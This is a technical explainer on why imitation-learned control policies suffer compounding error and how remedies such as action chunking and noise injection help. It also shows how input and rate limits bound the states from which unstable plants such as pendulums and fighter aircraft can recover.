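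The theorem holds however the learner uses the demonstrations. It covers behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from the recorded data, provided the algorithm never runs the plant. But it is a worst-case result about a specially constructed family of plants, and it does not show that most stable plants behave this way. It also assumes that the learner does not know the plant. An engineer with an accurate model could avoid the problem by rejecting every policy that fails to stabilise the plant.

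Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for plants that are unstable without feedback. They construct a family of such plants on which every learning algorithm has an execution error of at least a constant times the smaller of 2ᴴε_n and 1, even if the learned policy is random, changes abruptly or depends on the whole history. The expert stabilises each plant perfectly, but its demonstrations alone do not contain enough information for the learner to do the same.

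This theorem applies only to plants with many state variables. For a task of 100 steps, it requires a dimension of at least 43, so it does not cover the two-variable pendulum. In low dimensions, a learner can sometimes find out what it needs to know while it runs.

### Policies that escape the bound for stable plants

Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of the plant x(t+1) = ±ρx(t) + u(t), where ρ is greater than 1 and the sign is fixed but unknown. Under a policy with slope k, the closed-loop factor is k + ρ or k − ρ, and at least one of these always has magnitude greater than 1. A policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two inputs cancels the ±ρx term. A policy with memory can identify the sign from its first step and use the correct input from then on.

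A random policy can also work. If it chooses between the same two inputs with equal probability, each step has a 50% chance of sending the state to zero, where it stays. In the other runs the state keeps growing, but the share of these runs halves with every step. The noise in this policy depends on the state, so the policy is not simple in the paper's sense.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, consider random policies for which the probability of choosing different actions at two nearby states is at most proportional to the distance between the states. After a small deviation, such a policy usually takes the same action it would have taken on the expert's path, so it rarely feeds the deviation back into the plant. They prove that if the plant is stable, the execution error is at most proportional to H times the training error.

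This guarantee is less useful for copying a deterministic expert. If the expert's action changes continuously with the state, a policy that often repeats the same action at neighbouring states cannot match the expert exactly at all of them. Its training error therefore has a minimum above zero, and the bound multiplies that minimum by H.

Cao and Xie mainly study rounding. Many robot policies choose from a finite list of actions, so even a perfect copy differs slightly from the expert. They prove that with a stable plant and a random policy of the kind just described, the contribution of rounding grows no faster than H². But the rounding method matters, because a learned scheme can be accurate on the expert's data and still cause a large execution error, even on a stable plant. Sorting each input into fixed bins limits the error everywhere.

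### When demonstrations are varied enough

Ordinary behaviour cloning can succeed if the expert's data cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path. In the scalar example, suppose the copy's error is at most 0.01 at every deviation up to 0.1. The next deviation is then at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1, so a system that starts within this range stays there, and the policy only has to be accurate inside it.

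A low training error shows this kind of accuracy only if the data are spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues require the expert's states to have a probability density that changes gradually, so that the neighbours of a common state are also common. For smooth policies, a small average error then implies that the error is usually small throughout a neighbourhood of each state. In the two-plant example, by contrast, all the data near the origin lie on the line x₁ = 0, so a step off that line leads to states with no data.

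If the data are spread widely enough and the training error is small enough, the execution error provably grows at most in proportion to H, apart from a term for states near the edge of the covered region. This holds even if the plant is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilises it.

### A simulation of the difficult plant

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-variable version of plant A with a milder parameter. They gave each learner 8,192 demonstrations and ran each policy for up to 32 steps. The expert always keeps x₁ at zero, so they measured the largest deviation of x₁ from zero.

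Behaviour cloning with an ordinary network showed strong compounding error. As training went on, its error on held-out expert data fell while its deviation in operation rose. A *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by refining random noise in stages, did better, especially when it predicted 4 or 8 actions at a time and carried them out without checking the state in between.

Zero input and purely random input both gave larger deviations at first, but these deviations did not accumulate, and eventually both methods did better than all the learned policies. Although neither imitates the expert well, both did well because the plant is stable without feedback. This confirms that the learned feedback was causing the learned policies' deviations to grow.

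### Action chunking

In *action chunking*, which is common in robotics, a policy predicts several actions and carries them out without feedback. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) examines when chunking prevents compounding error. Simchowitz and Pfrommer co-wrote this paper too.

In the theorem, a chunk is the sequence of inputs that a policy would give if it ran on an internal model of the plant from the current state. The policy and the internal model must form a stable loop, but the model need not be accurate. The real plant must be stable without feedback.

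Suppose two chunks start from slightly different states. Because the internal loop is stable, the inputs in the two chunks converge. The real plant also damps the effects of the initial state difference and the input differences. If the chunks are long enough, the two trajectories end closer together than they began, and the same happens in the next chunk. Within a chunk, the policy receives no state feedback, so it cannot amplify the deviation.

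Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared error in operation is at most a constant times the squared training error, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and policy. The policy must carry out the chunk, because predicting a long sequence but using only its first action does not give the same protection.

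They tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task for a robot arm, using 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert with access to the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted had much less effect. The policy chose target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them. Because the plant that the policy controls includes this low-level controller, it is stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

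### Noise injection

For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's inputs during demonstrations, which pushes the system off its usual path. They record the input the expert intended, without the noise, so the data show how the expert recovers.

In the scalar example, noise makes the deviation d vary around zero, with a standard deviation about 2.3 times that of the noise. The recordings now include pairs such as d = 0.02 and u = −0.006. These pairs determine the slope of −0.3, which the original demonstrations left undetermined.

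Noise added to the inputs during data collection pushes the system in the same directions as a learner's mistakes, which also enter through the inputs. It therefore provides the most data where input errors have the largest effect, so it does not need to reach every state.

For smooth plants and policies, Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error in operation grows at most in proportion to the task length if half the demonstrations have noise. The expert must stabilise the plant, but the plant can be unstable without the expert. This result does not contradict the lower bound for unstable plants, because that bound applies only to demonstrations without noise.

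On HalfCheetah, whose six inputs range from −1 to 1, the largest noise level changed each input by about 0.4. Training on the noisy inputs failed badly, but training on the intended inputs improved performance. The method also needs clean demonstrations because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear plant, so a learner with only noisy demonstrations may not have enough data on the path it is supposed to follow. In the HalfCheetah tests, though, the exact mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

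With enough noise, simple noise injection performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and as DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to match the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than simple noise injection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by the unfinished policy in DAgger and to overly aggressive noise in DART. Simple noise injection also needs only one round of data collection and never has to run the learned policy during training.

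### How much of chunking's benefit comes from compounding error?

Chunking could help robots for other reasons. For example, human demonstrators often pause, and a policy that receives only the current state has no record of how long it has already waited. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects using *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

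Even in a plant where two states never move further apart when they receive the same input, the error of a one-step policy can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps in the worst case. For a policy that uses chunks of k actions, the error bound is proportional to (k + 1)^(H/k), and the same bound holds for a policy with a delay of k steps. For H = 100 and k = 10, the growth factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to guarantee good performance. The reduction comes from using older observations, which have accumulated less error, and not from making fewer decisions.

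For a robot arm that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, the reported error growth is much milder, scaling as H² for a one-step policy and as H²/k with chunks or delays.

The table shows some of their success rates in simulation. Libero-90 is a set of 90 manipulation tasks, and Square and Tool Hang are harder single tasks. The last column is for a policy that uses a new random delay at each step.

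| Task | One step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay is enough to match chunking on Libero-90 but not on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking also works like an ensemble, because the policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. The results with random delays support this explanation.

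Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested how much compounding error matters by writing a scripted expert for a simulated furniture-assembly task. One version of the expert used only information the policy could also see, while another had hidden plans and pauses. With 100 demonstrations from the first version, the policy did best when it carried out four actions between checks of the state, which suggests that compounding error was significant. With 200 or more, it did best when it checked the state at every step. Policies that copied the expert with hidden plans continued to benefit from carrying out more actions between checks.

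They also gave the policies three rounds of a DAgger variant in which the expert takes over after a failure begins, adding 40 corrections per round. The best chunk length shifted only slightly for the expert without hidden information and not noticeably for the expert with it. If compounding error were the main reason for using chunks, the corrections should have made short chunks much more competitive.

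These findings limit what we can conclude from Zhang and colleagues' Tool Hang experiment about robots trained on larger datasets. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the experiment's small dataset of 100 demonstrations may have inflated the compounding error. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successful runs could have made its behaviour appear to depend on hidden information.

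Lazzati and colleagues, however, found Libero tasks where chunking helped considerably even though a one-step policy predicted the human's actions almost as well as a chunked one. Libero provides only 50 demonstrations per task, so the two studies' findings could both hold if compounding error matters most when data are scarce.

### Remedies for an unstable plant

The guarantee for action chunking and Cao and Xie's results both require a plant that is stable without feedback. The bound for delayed policies excludes plants with an unstable mode, because nearby states in such plants move apart even under the same input. None of these results apply to the upright pendulum, which is unstable without feedback.

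Some robot policies carry out chunks of actions lasting between half a second and a second. Without feedback, a small lean of the pendulum described earlier grows about sevenfold in half a second and more than 40-fold in a full second. Delayed feedback can also prevent stabilisation. In the scalar plant d(t+1) = 1.2d(t) + u(t), a policy that multiplies a single past deviation by a fixed gain cannot stabilise the system if that deviation is five or more steps old.

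Noise injection, DAgger and naturally varied demonstrations supply the missing information about how the expert responds to deviations. For the pendulum, this means recording leans and swings that a steady expert would normally prevent. These methods do not require the plant to be stable by itself.

In its basic form, the theorem on noise injection assumes that the expert's feedback makes the effect of any disturbance fade, however large. No expert can satisfy this for an upright pendulum with a weak motor, because the motor cannot stop the rod from falling once it leans too far. Zhang and colleagues note that a local version is enough, in which recovery is guaranteed only for small disturbances. The noise must then be weak enough to keep the rod where the expert can still bring it back.

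## Why do input limits make recovery impossible from some large states?

An unstable mode grows at a rate proportional to its size, but an actuator's output has a fixed maximum. Beyond some distance from the operating point, the mode grows faster than the actuator can counteract, so no policy can bring the state back.

### One unstable variable

The simplest example is the plant

x′ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

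If x = 1.1, the strongest inward input, −1, leaves x′ = 0.1, so x still increases. As x increases, so does x′. Even under full inward input, the excess over 1 grows 2.7-fold per unit of time, so x passes 2 after 2.3 units and 11 after 4.6. At exactly x = 1, full inward input holds the state still but cannot move it toward 0.

Every start between −1 and 1 is recoverable. Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues simulated this plant together with a second, stable variable in *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*. One of their policies was u = −3x, cut off at ±1. For x alone, its region of attraction is the whole interval between −1 and 1, and the same is true of u = −kx with the same cutoff for any k above 1. With a higher gain, the input reaches its limit closer to x = 0, but the region stays the same.

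Recovery slows near the boundary. Under full input, the state takes 2.3 time units to reach zero from 0.9 and 4.6 from 0.99. Smaller disturbances can also prevent recovery there. A steady outward push of 0.2 uses a fifth of the input, which moves the boundary from 1 to 0.8.

For the general one-variable plant x′ = ax + bu, with a > 0 and |u| ≤ ū, the boundary is at

|x| = |b|ū/a.

Solving the equation shows why no policy can do better. After a time t,

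e^(−at)x(t) = x(0) + ∫ e^(−as) b u(s) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t. To bring x to zero, the integral has to cancel x(0). The factor e^(−as) makes later inputs count for less, because the deviation has grown by the time they act. Even full input for ever adds up to only |b|ū/a. The calculation makes no assumption about how anyone chooses u(s), so the limit applies equally to a hand-written rule, a neural network and an input sequence computed with perfect knowledge of the plant. A motor twice as strong doubles the recoverable range, and a plant that diverges twice as fast halves it.

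### Speed counts as well as position

Without friction, the linear model of a pendulum near upright is

x″ = ω²x − u, with |u| ≤ ū,

where x is the lean in radians, ω² = g/l, and u is the motor's torque divided by ml², counted as positive when it pushes the rod back from a positive lean. The combination z = x + x′/ω turns this into a one-variable problem, because differentiating it gives

z′ = ωz − u/ω.

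This is the plant x′ = ax + bu with a = ω and |b| = 1/ω, so recovery requires

|x + x′/ω| < ū/ω².

The other combination, x − x′/ω, decays without help from the motor, so the condition on z is also sufficient.

Suppose the rod is 0.5 m long and the motor's maximum torque is half the gravity torque on a horizontal rod. Then ω is about 4.4 per second and ū/ω² is 0.5. The motor can recover the rod from rest at a lean of up to 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. At 20°, it can't recover the rod if the rod is already falling faster than about 38° per second. At 40°, it can't recover a rod at rest, but it can recover one swinging towards upright at between about 50° and 300° per second. A slower rod stops too soon and falls back, while a faster one passes upright too fast for the motor to catch it on the other side.

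A limit stated as an angle therefore applies only to states at rest. In the plane of lean angle and angular velocity, the linear model's recoverable states form a sloping strip. The strip extends indefinitely toward states that combine a large lean with a large velocity back toward upright, but the linear model is unreliable that far out.

### A Lyapunov argument in reverse

Suárez, Alvarez and Alvarez (1995), in *Regions of Attraction of Closed-Loop Linear Systems with Saturated Linear Feedback*, extended the result to any number of state variables. They write the plant as x′ = Ax + bu, where x now lists all the state variables and the constants in A and b describe the plant. Each mode of the plant has an eigenvalue, a number whose real part is the rate at which the mode grows. If the real part is negative, the mode decays.

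Suppose first that every eigenvalue has a positive real part. A positive-definite matrix P then exists with PA + AᵀP = I, where I is the identity matrix. Positive-definite means that V = xᵀPx is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Along any motion of the plant,

V′ = ‖x‖² + 2(xᵀPb)u ≥ ‖x‖² − 2ū‖P‖‖b‖‖x‖.

The term ‖x‖² comes from the plant's own divergence and grows with the square of the distance from the origin. The input can subtract at most an amount proportional to that distance, so V increases for every allowed input once ‖x‖ exceeds 2ū‖P‖‖b‖.

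A state outside this ball could still move closer to the origin while V increases, so the ball itself may not bound the region of attraction. The sublevel sets of V are ellipsoids, and V increases at every state outside the smallest ellipsoid that contains the ball. A state that starts outside this ellipsoid can therefore never enter it, so the region of attraction must lie within it. This reverses the usual Lyapunov argument, which proves that states starting inside a set stay there.

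Suárez and colleagues studied linear feedback with a cut-off, but this proof uses only the maximum size of the input. They note that it holds for any bounded control law, including nonlinear laws and laws with several inputs.

For a plant with one variable, P is 1/(2a) and the radius comes out at |b|ū/a, which is the exact limit. With more variables the ellipsoid can be far too large. Take the plant

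x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = 2x₂ + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

The ellipse extends to 1.41 along x₁ and 2 along x₂, but x₁ alone is recoverable only up to 1, and x₂ alone only up to 0.5. The argument therefore proves that a boundary exists but gives a poor estimate of where it is.

Most plants have both unstable modes, which grow, and stable modes, which decay. For these plants, Suárez and colleagues change coordinates to separate the two groups and apply the same argument to the unstable modes alone. The argument bounds the region of attraction in the unstable directions but not in the stable ones. For plants with exactly one unstable mode, they proved that no policy within the input limit ū can recover a state whose unstable coordinate has reached |b|ū/λ, where b is the input's effect on that coordinate and λ is its growth rate.

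In the two-variable example of Favez and colleagues, the null controllable region is the strip |x₁| < 1, with no restriction on the stable variable x₂. Each edge of the strip contains an equilibrium where the saturated input exactly balances the growth of x₁.

### Plants that bounded inputs can stabilise from anywhere

A hanging pendulum with the same weak motor has no such boundary, because it has no unstable mode whose growth the motor must overcome. Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994), in *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, proved that a bounded policy can stabilise a linear plant from every starting state if the plant has no eigenvalue with a positive real part and is stabilisable, meaning the input can influence every mode that does not decay by itself.

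Both conditions are necessary for recovery from every state. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, the argument for one unstable variable shows that recovery is impossible from some states. If the input has no effect on a mode that does not decay, no policy can remove a deviation in that mode, however strong the actuator.

The borderline case is a mode that neither grows nor decays. For x′ = u with |u| ≤ 1, a late input moves the state as much as an early one, so the total effect of the inputs can grow without limit over time. The state can therefore reach zero from x = 1,000, though it takes at least 1,000 time units. Dantam and Pouly (2020), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, describe a car with a booster at each end that must stop at a given point. The car's position and speed can drift but do not grow exponentially, and limited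 boosters can bring it to rest at the target from any position and speed.

Sussmann and colleagues gave two constructions for such policies. One chains together linear maps and saturations, and the other has the form of a neural network with one hidden layer. They proved that a suitable policy exists, but an arbitrary linear policy with its output capped at the input limit may still fail from some states.

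### The shape of the null controllable region

Even a controllable plant may be unable to return to the origin from some states because, as Hu and Lin point out, those states need larger inputs than the actuators can deliver. The states from which it can return form its null controllable region, which Lin, Qiu and Hu (2002) worked out in *An explicit description of null controllable regions of linear systems*. Dantam and Pouly restate the theorems for the states a plant can reach from the origin, which is the same problem with time run backwards.

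If the plant is controllable and has only unstable modes, the null controllable region is bounded and convex, contains the origin and excludes its boundary. If no mode is unstable, the region is the whole state space. For a plant with both kinds of mode, the engineer can find the region for the unstable modes alone and then allow any value of the other coordinates.

For one input with |u| ≤ 1 and only unstable modes, the boundary consists of the points

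∫ e^(−At) b · sgn(cᵀe^(−At)b) dt,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, sgn is the sign of a number and c is any nonzero vector. Each c specifies a direction in the state space. The formula gives the limit of recovery in that direction. To get there, the input must always be at full strength, and its sign at each moment must be the one that helps most in that direction. The matrix exponential e^(−At) discounts later inputs, as e^(−as) does for one variable. Reaching the origin from a boundary point would take infinitely long, which is why the boundary is not part of the region.

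When the eigenvalues are real, the sign changes at most n − 1 times in a plant with n state variables. In the example with growth rates of 1 and 2, it changes at most once, and the integral is easy to evaluate. The recoverable states are those with

(1 + x₁)²/4 − 1/2 < x₂ < 1/2 − (1 − x₁)²/4.

The set of recoverable states is a thin lens running from (−1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5). Its area is a third of that of the rectangle |x₁| < 1, |x₂| < 0.5, and the ellipse from the Lyapunov argument is about 13 times as large as the lens. The state (0, 0.4) lies outside the lens, although it would seem recoverable if each mode were checked separately. Both variables share one actuator, so an input strong enough to bring x₂ back from 0.4 pushes x₁ too far away.

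With several inputs, the region is the set of all sums of one state from each single-input region. Dantam and Pouly found that deciding exactly whether a state belongs to such a region can be very hard, and for some plants their algorithms depend on an unproved conjecture in number theory. The difficulty concerns states on the boundary. Other algorithms can enclose the boundary between two polytopes (shapes with flat faces) as closely as an engineer wants.

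### How far a pendulum can lean

These theorems apply to linear plants, but a real pendulum is nonlinear because its gravity torque is proportional to the sine of its angle. Let n be the actuator's strength relative to gravity, which is maximum torque divided by mgl for a motor at the hinge and maximum acceleration divided by g for a cart.

A hinge motor with maximum torque nmgl can hold a rod motionless at an angle ψ from upright if mgl sin ψ ≤ nmgl, so the limit is arcsin n. A cart's push produces less torque as the rod leans, so its condition is tan ψ ≤ n. *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control* (Åström and Furuta, 1996) gives this limit as arctan n. Linearizing either model gives a limit of n radians.

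| Authority n | Hinge motor | Cart | Either linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 26.6° | 28.6° |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 42.0° | 51.6° |
| 2 | none | 63.4° | 114.6° |

Linearisation can therefore underestimate or overestimate the angle from which the rod can recover. When the input is limited to half of gravity, the linear model slightly underestimates this angle for the hinge motor, because it overstates the torque of gravity. It overestimates the angle for the cart, because it also ignores the cart's loss of leverage. An engineer who trusted the linear limit for the cart would count a motionless rod at 28° as safe, although no available input can bring it directly back up.

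The table also shows that recovery depends on where the actuator is placed as well as how strong it is. A hinge motor with n above 1 can lift the rod from any angle. A cart can only recover the rod from angles below 90°, however hard it accelerates, because its acceleration exerts no torque on the rod at 90°.

These limits apply to a rod at rest. For a moving rod without friction, an energy balance gives the corresponding limit on speed. An upright rod cannot recover if a push makes it move so fast that it is still moving outwards when it reaches the static limit, even with the actuator opposing it at full strength all the way. For the 0.5 m rod and n = 0.5, that speed is 128°/s with the hinge motor and 123°/s with the cart, compared with 127°/s in the linear model. The linear model is more accurate for these speeds than it was for the angles.

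### Falling and swinging up again

A pendulum that has passed its limit falls and swings through the bottom, and a policy that can add energy on each swing may eventually raise it again. The linear model doesn't capture this recovery, because in that model a state past the limit keeps growing.

Åström and Furuta define the energy of a pendulum on a moving pivot as zero when the rod stands upright at rest and −2mgl when it hangs at rest. The energy changes at the rate −mlaθ′ cos θ, where a is the acceleration of the pivot, θ is the rod's angle from upright and θ′ is the rate of change of θ. Their policy therefore accelerates the pivot in whichever direction increases the energy, and reduces the acceleration as the energy approaches zero. The rod then rises towards upright, where a separate balancing policy catches it.

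The number of swings needed to raise a rod hanging at rest depends on n, the pivot's maximum acceleration as a multiple of gravity. One swing is enough if n is 4/3. Two swings require an n of 0.577, three require 0.388, and ten require 0.128. A cart with an n of 0.5 can therefore raise the rod in three swings, even though it cannot stop a fall from 27°.

Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on what counts as recovery. The angular limits in the table bound the pendulum's null controllable region only if a fall counts as failure, not if the rod may pass through every angle and return to upright from below. Åström and Furuta also leave out friction and assume that the pivot can move at any speed, whereas a laboratory cart may run out of track. An aircraft near the ground cannot recover by falling first, as the pendulum can.

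### Rate limits

Actuators have a maximum speed as well as a maximum output. A hydraulic ram that moves an aircraft's control surface, for instance, takes time to travel its full range. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, discussed both limits in *Respect the Unstable*, his 1989 lecture on controlling dangerous systems.

Stein derives the magnitude limit from motion along an unstable mode, much as for the one-variable plant above, and adds that the argument also holds for rate limits, without working it out. One way to do so is to treat the input's rate of change as the new input. For x′ = ax + bu with |u′| ≤ r, let w = x + bu/a. Then

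w′ = aw + (b/a)u′,

which is again an unstable plant with a bounded input. Recovery requires

|x + bu/a| < |b|r/a².

If the actuator starts from zero, the recoverable range is inversely proportional to the square of the growth rate a, so a plant that diverges twice as fast has a quarter of the range. This limit applies even to an actuator with no maximum output.

Take x′ = x + u again, with |u| ≤ 1 and now also |u′| ≤ 1. If the input starts at zero, it needs one time unit to reach full strength, and the recoverable range shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.63. If the input starts at +1, even x = 0 is unrecoverable, because the actuator needs two time units to reverse fully and by then x has reached 2. Recovery can therefore depend as much on the actuator's position as on the plant's state, and a policy that ignores the actuator's position responds to x = 0 the same way whether or not it is recoverable.

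### The X-29 and the JAS 39

Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, its unstable mode grew at a rate of 6 per second, so without control a deviation would double in just over a tenth of a second. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

In a simulation, Stein added rate limits to a prototype X-29 controller and applied step commands of increasing size. Small commands produced the response that linear theory predicts, with about 100% overshoot. Under larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum rate and their motion became triangular. When the command was then increased very slightly, the simulated aircraft diverged. Because the simulation tested only one controller, it shows the edge of that controller's region of attraction, which may lie well inside the null controllable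 region. The real X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident.

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, was also unstable by design. Stein puts its divergence rate at about half the X-29's. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, during one of its first test flights. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error. The official conclusions were still not out when Stein gave the lecture that December, so Stein relied on media reports that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits.

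Later findings support that account. In notes added to the printed lecture, Stein attributes the crash to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm. Statens haverikommission, the Swedish accident investigation board, states in its report on that crash, *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), that deficiencies in the control system caused both accidents. Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, a museum's history of the aircraft, describes the 1989 crash as one in which the pilot and the control system came to oppose each other.

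The 1993 report explains how this can happen in a *pilot-induced oscillation*, where the aircraft does not respond as the pilot expects and the pilot's reflexive corrections keep it swinging. Rate limits are one cause, because a control surface moving at its maximum speed lags behind the command. The Gripen's control system had to both carry out the pilot's commands and stabilise the airframe. The pilot can end such an oscillation only by letting go of the stick.

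The board also describes a "cliff effect", in which the Gripen handled normally until it suddenly became uncontrollable. A conventional aircraft handles progressively worse as it approaches its limits, which warns the pilot. In Saab's simulations, turbulence increased step by step until the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Once the four wing surfaces were rate-limited for more than about 2% of the task on average, pilots had to compensate very extensively to keep control, and they rated the handling worse than 8 on a scale where 10 means loss of control.

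The test aircraft had a warning for rate-limited surfaces, but its designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms. At half the X-29's highest growth rate, an uncontrolled deviation would grow about 20-fold in that time. Pilots may also fly a ground simulator too gently to reach the rate limits. In comparable landings, all three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, and one had an activity score of 7 in the simulator and 24 in the air.

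Neither crash proves that the aircraft was beyond recovery when the oscillations began. After the second accident, Saab redesigned the control laws again, this time successfully, so a large part of the problem lay in the policy. Stein expected such redesigns to have a drawback, because a controller that demands less speed from the actuators also rejects disturbances less well, especially on an unstable aircraft.

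Stein attributes the failure to control the Chernobyl reactor in 1986 to too little control authority, applied too slowly, though Stein calls this interpretation very simplified. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates from the final power rise that this instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second. When power began to climb, the automatic controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at their maximum rate, but power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein argues that there would have been enough time to save the plant if operators had not earlier switched off the circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

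## How can a policy lose stability before the physical limit is reached?

A policy may recover from only a small part of the null controllable region because of its design, even though the actuator is strong enough for recovery from anywhere in that region.

Hu and Lin (2001), in *Stabilization on Null Controllable Region*, call local stabilisation under an input limit trivial. Any linear policy that stabilises the system without the limit also does so with it, provided the state starts close enough to the operating point that the command never reaches the limit. For them, the main design question is the size of the region of attraction.

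### Saturation lowers the effective gain

If a policy commands twice the input limit, the actuator delivers half the command, which is what a policy with half the gain would have commanded. The *effective gain* is the delivered input divided by the state, and it falls as the command grows past the limit.

In the earlier plant x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the policy u = −3x has a gain of 3, and the loop is stable for any gain above 1. At x = 0.5 the policy commands −1.5 but the actuator delivers −1, so the effective gain is 2. The effective gain falls to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and to 1 at x = 1, the boundary of the null controllable region. In this plant it becomes too low only where recovery is physically impossible. In plants with more state variables, the effective gain can destabilize the loop well before the state reaches that boundary.

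The effective gain changes as the state moves, so treating it as constant can guide the analysis but cannot prove stability. Li, Huang and Zhao (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation*, make this idea exact. They write the delivered input as the command plus a *dead-zone* term, which is zero while the command is within the limit and equals the shortfall beyond it. They then bound this term and use noisy data to compute both a linear policy and a region from which the saturated loop returns.

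### Faster eigenvalues, smaller region

In their 1995 paper, Suárez and colleagues give an example with two unstable modes:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −6x₁ + 5x₂ + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Its eigenvalues without feedback are 2 and 3. The policy

u = (6 − 4α²)x₁ − (4α + 5)x₂

moves both to −2α, so without an input limit a larger α gives a faster return. (The printed formula has the square on the other coefficient, which would not have this effect.) With the limit, Suárez and colleagues report that the boundary of the region of attraction is a *limit cycle*, a closed orbit that the state would follow for ever, and that this cycle shrinks to the origin as α grows. For large α, an energy balance puts its widest point at about x₁ = 0.3/α, so doubling the speed of the design halves the recoverable range.

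For example, suppose the plant starts at rest at x₁ = 0.1. Without input, x₁ would move towards zero, pass it and diverge on the other side. The policy u = −10x₂ brakes this motion and brings the state to the origin, with a command that never exceeds 0.89.

The policy with α = 5 is u = −94x₁ − 25x₂, which places both eigenvalues at −10. Its first command is −9.4, which the actuator cuts to −1. This input pushes x₁ towards zero, the direction it is already moving. Within 0.08 time units, while x₁ is still about 0.095, the state is moving too fast for any allowed input to stop it. Without the input limit, the same policy would have braked hard enough later.

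### Raising the gain in the right direction

High gain is not always harmful. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the linear policy that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs over time. In *Null controllability and stabilization of linear systems subject to asymmetric actuator saturation*, Hu, Pitsillides and Lin (2000) studied plants with two state variables and two unstable modes. They proved that under a saturated LQR policy, a single limit cycle forms the boundary of the region of attraction. Multiplying all the LQR gains by a large enough common factor brings this region as close as desired to the null controllable region. The result also covers actuators that can push harder in one direction than the other.

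For the plant with eigenvalues 2 and 3, an LQR design that puts almost no weight on the state gives u = −10x₂. The table compares how far from the origin the plant can start at rest and still return.

| Policy | Closed-loop eigenvalues | Largest recoverable x₁ at rest |
|---|---|---|
| u = −94x₁ − 25x₂ | −10 and −10 | about 0.05 |
| u = −10x₂ | −2 and −3 | about 0.125 |
| u = −20x₂ | −0.41 and −14.6 | about 0.145 |
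| Best possible | – | 0.167 |

Doubling the LQR gain widens the range from 75% to 87% of the physical limit, but it also slows the return, because the slowest part of the motion decays at a rate of 0.41 instead of 2. Raising the gain further brings the range closer to 0.167 and the slowest decay rate closer to zero.

With only one unstable mode, a simpler policy can keep the whole null controllable region. Suárez and colleagues proved that a linear policy does this, whatever its gain, if it moves the unstable eigenvalue and leaves the stable ones where they are. They also studied a linear model of a chemical reactor with eigenvalues 0.75 and −3, controlled through its coolant temperature. When they moved both eigenvalues to the same value, the region of states the policy could recover remained an unbounded strip as long as that value was above −4.14. With faster eigenvalues, the region became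 a bounded patch inside an unstable limit cycle, which excluded states that a gentler policy could recover.

### Spoiling a stable plant

A badly chosen policy can prevent even a stable plant from returning to its operating point. Another plant from the 1995 paper has three state variables and eigenvalues −1, −2 and −3, so it returns to the origin from every state if the input is zero. The policy moves all three eigenvalues to the same value λ, again with |u| ≤ 1.

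In simulation, the plant still returned to the origin from every starting state when λ was between −29 and 0. At about −29.1 a closed orbit appeared, and below −29.2 there were two limit cycles, one of them stable, so the plant oscillates forever from some starting states. The oscillation stays bounded because the plant is stable and the input is limited.

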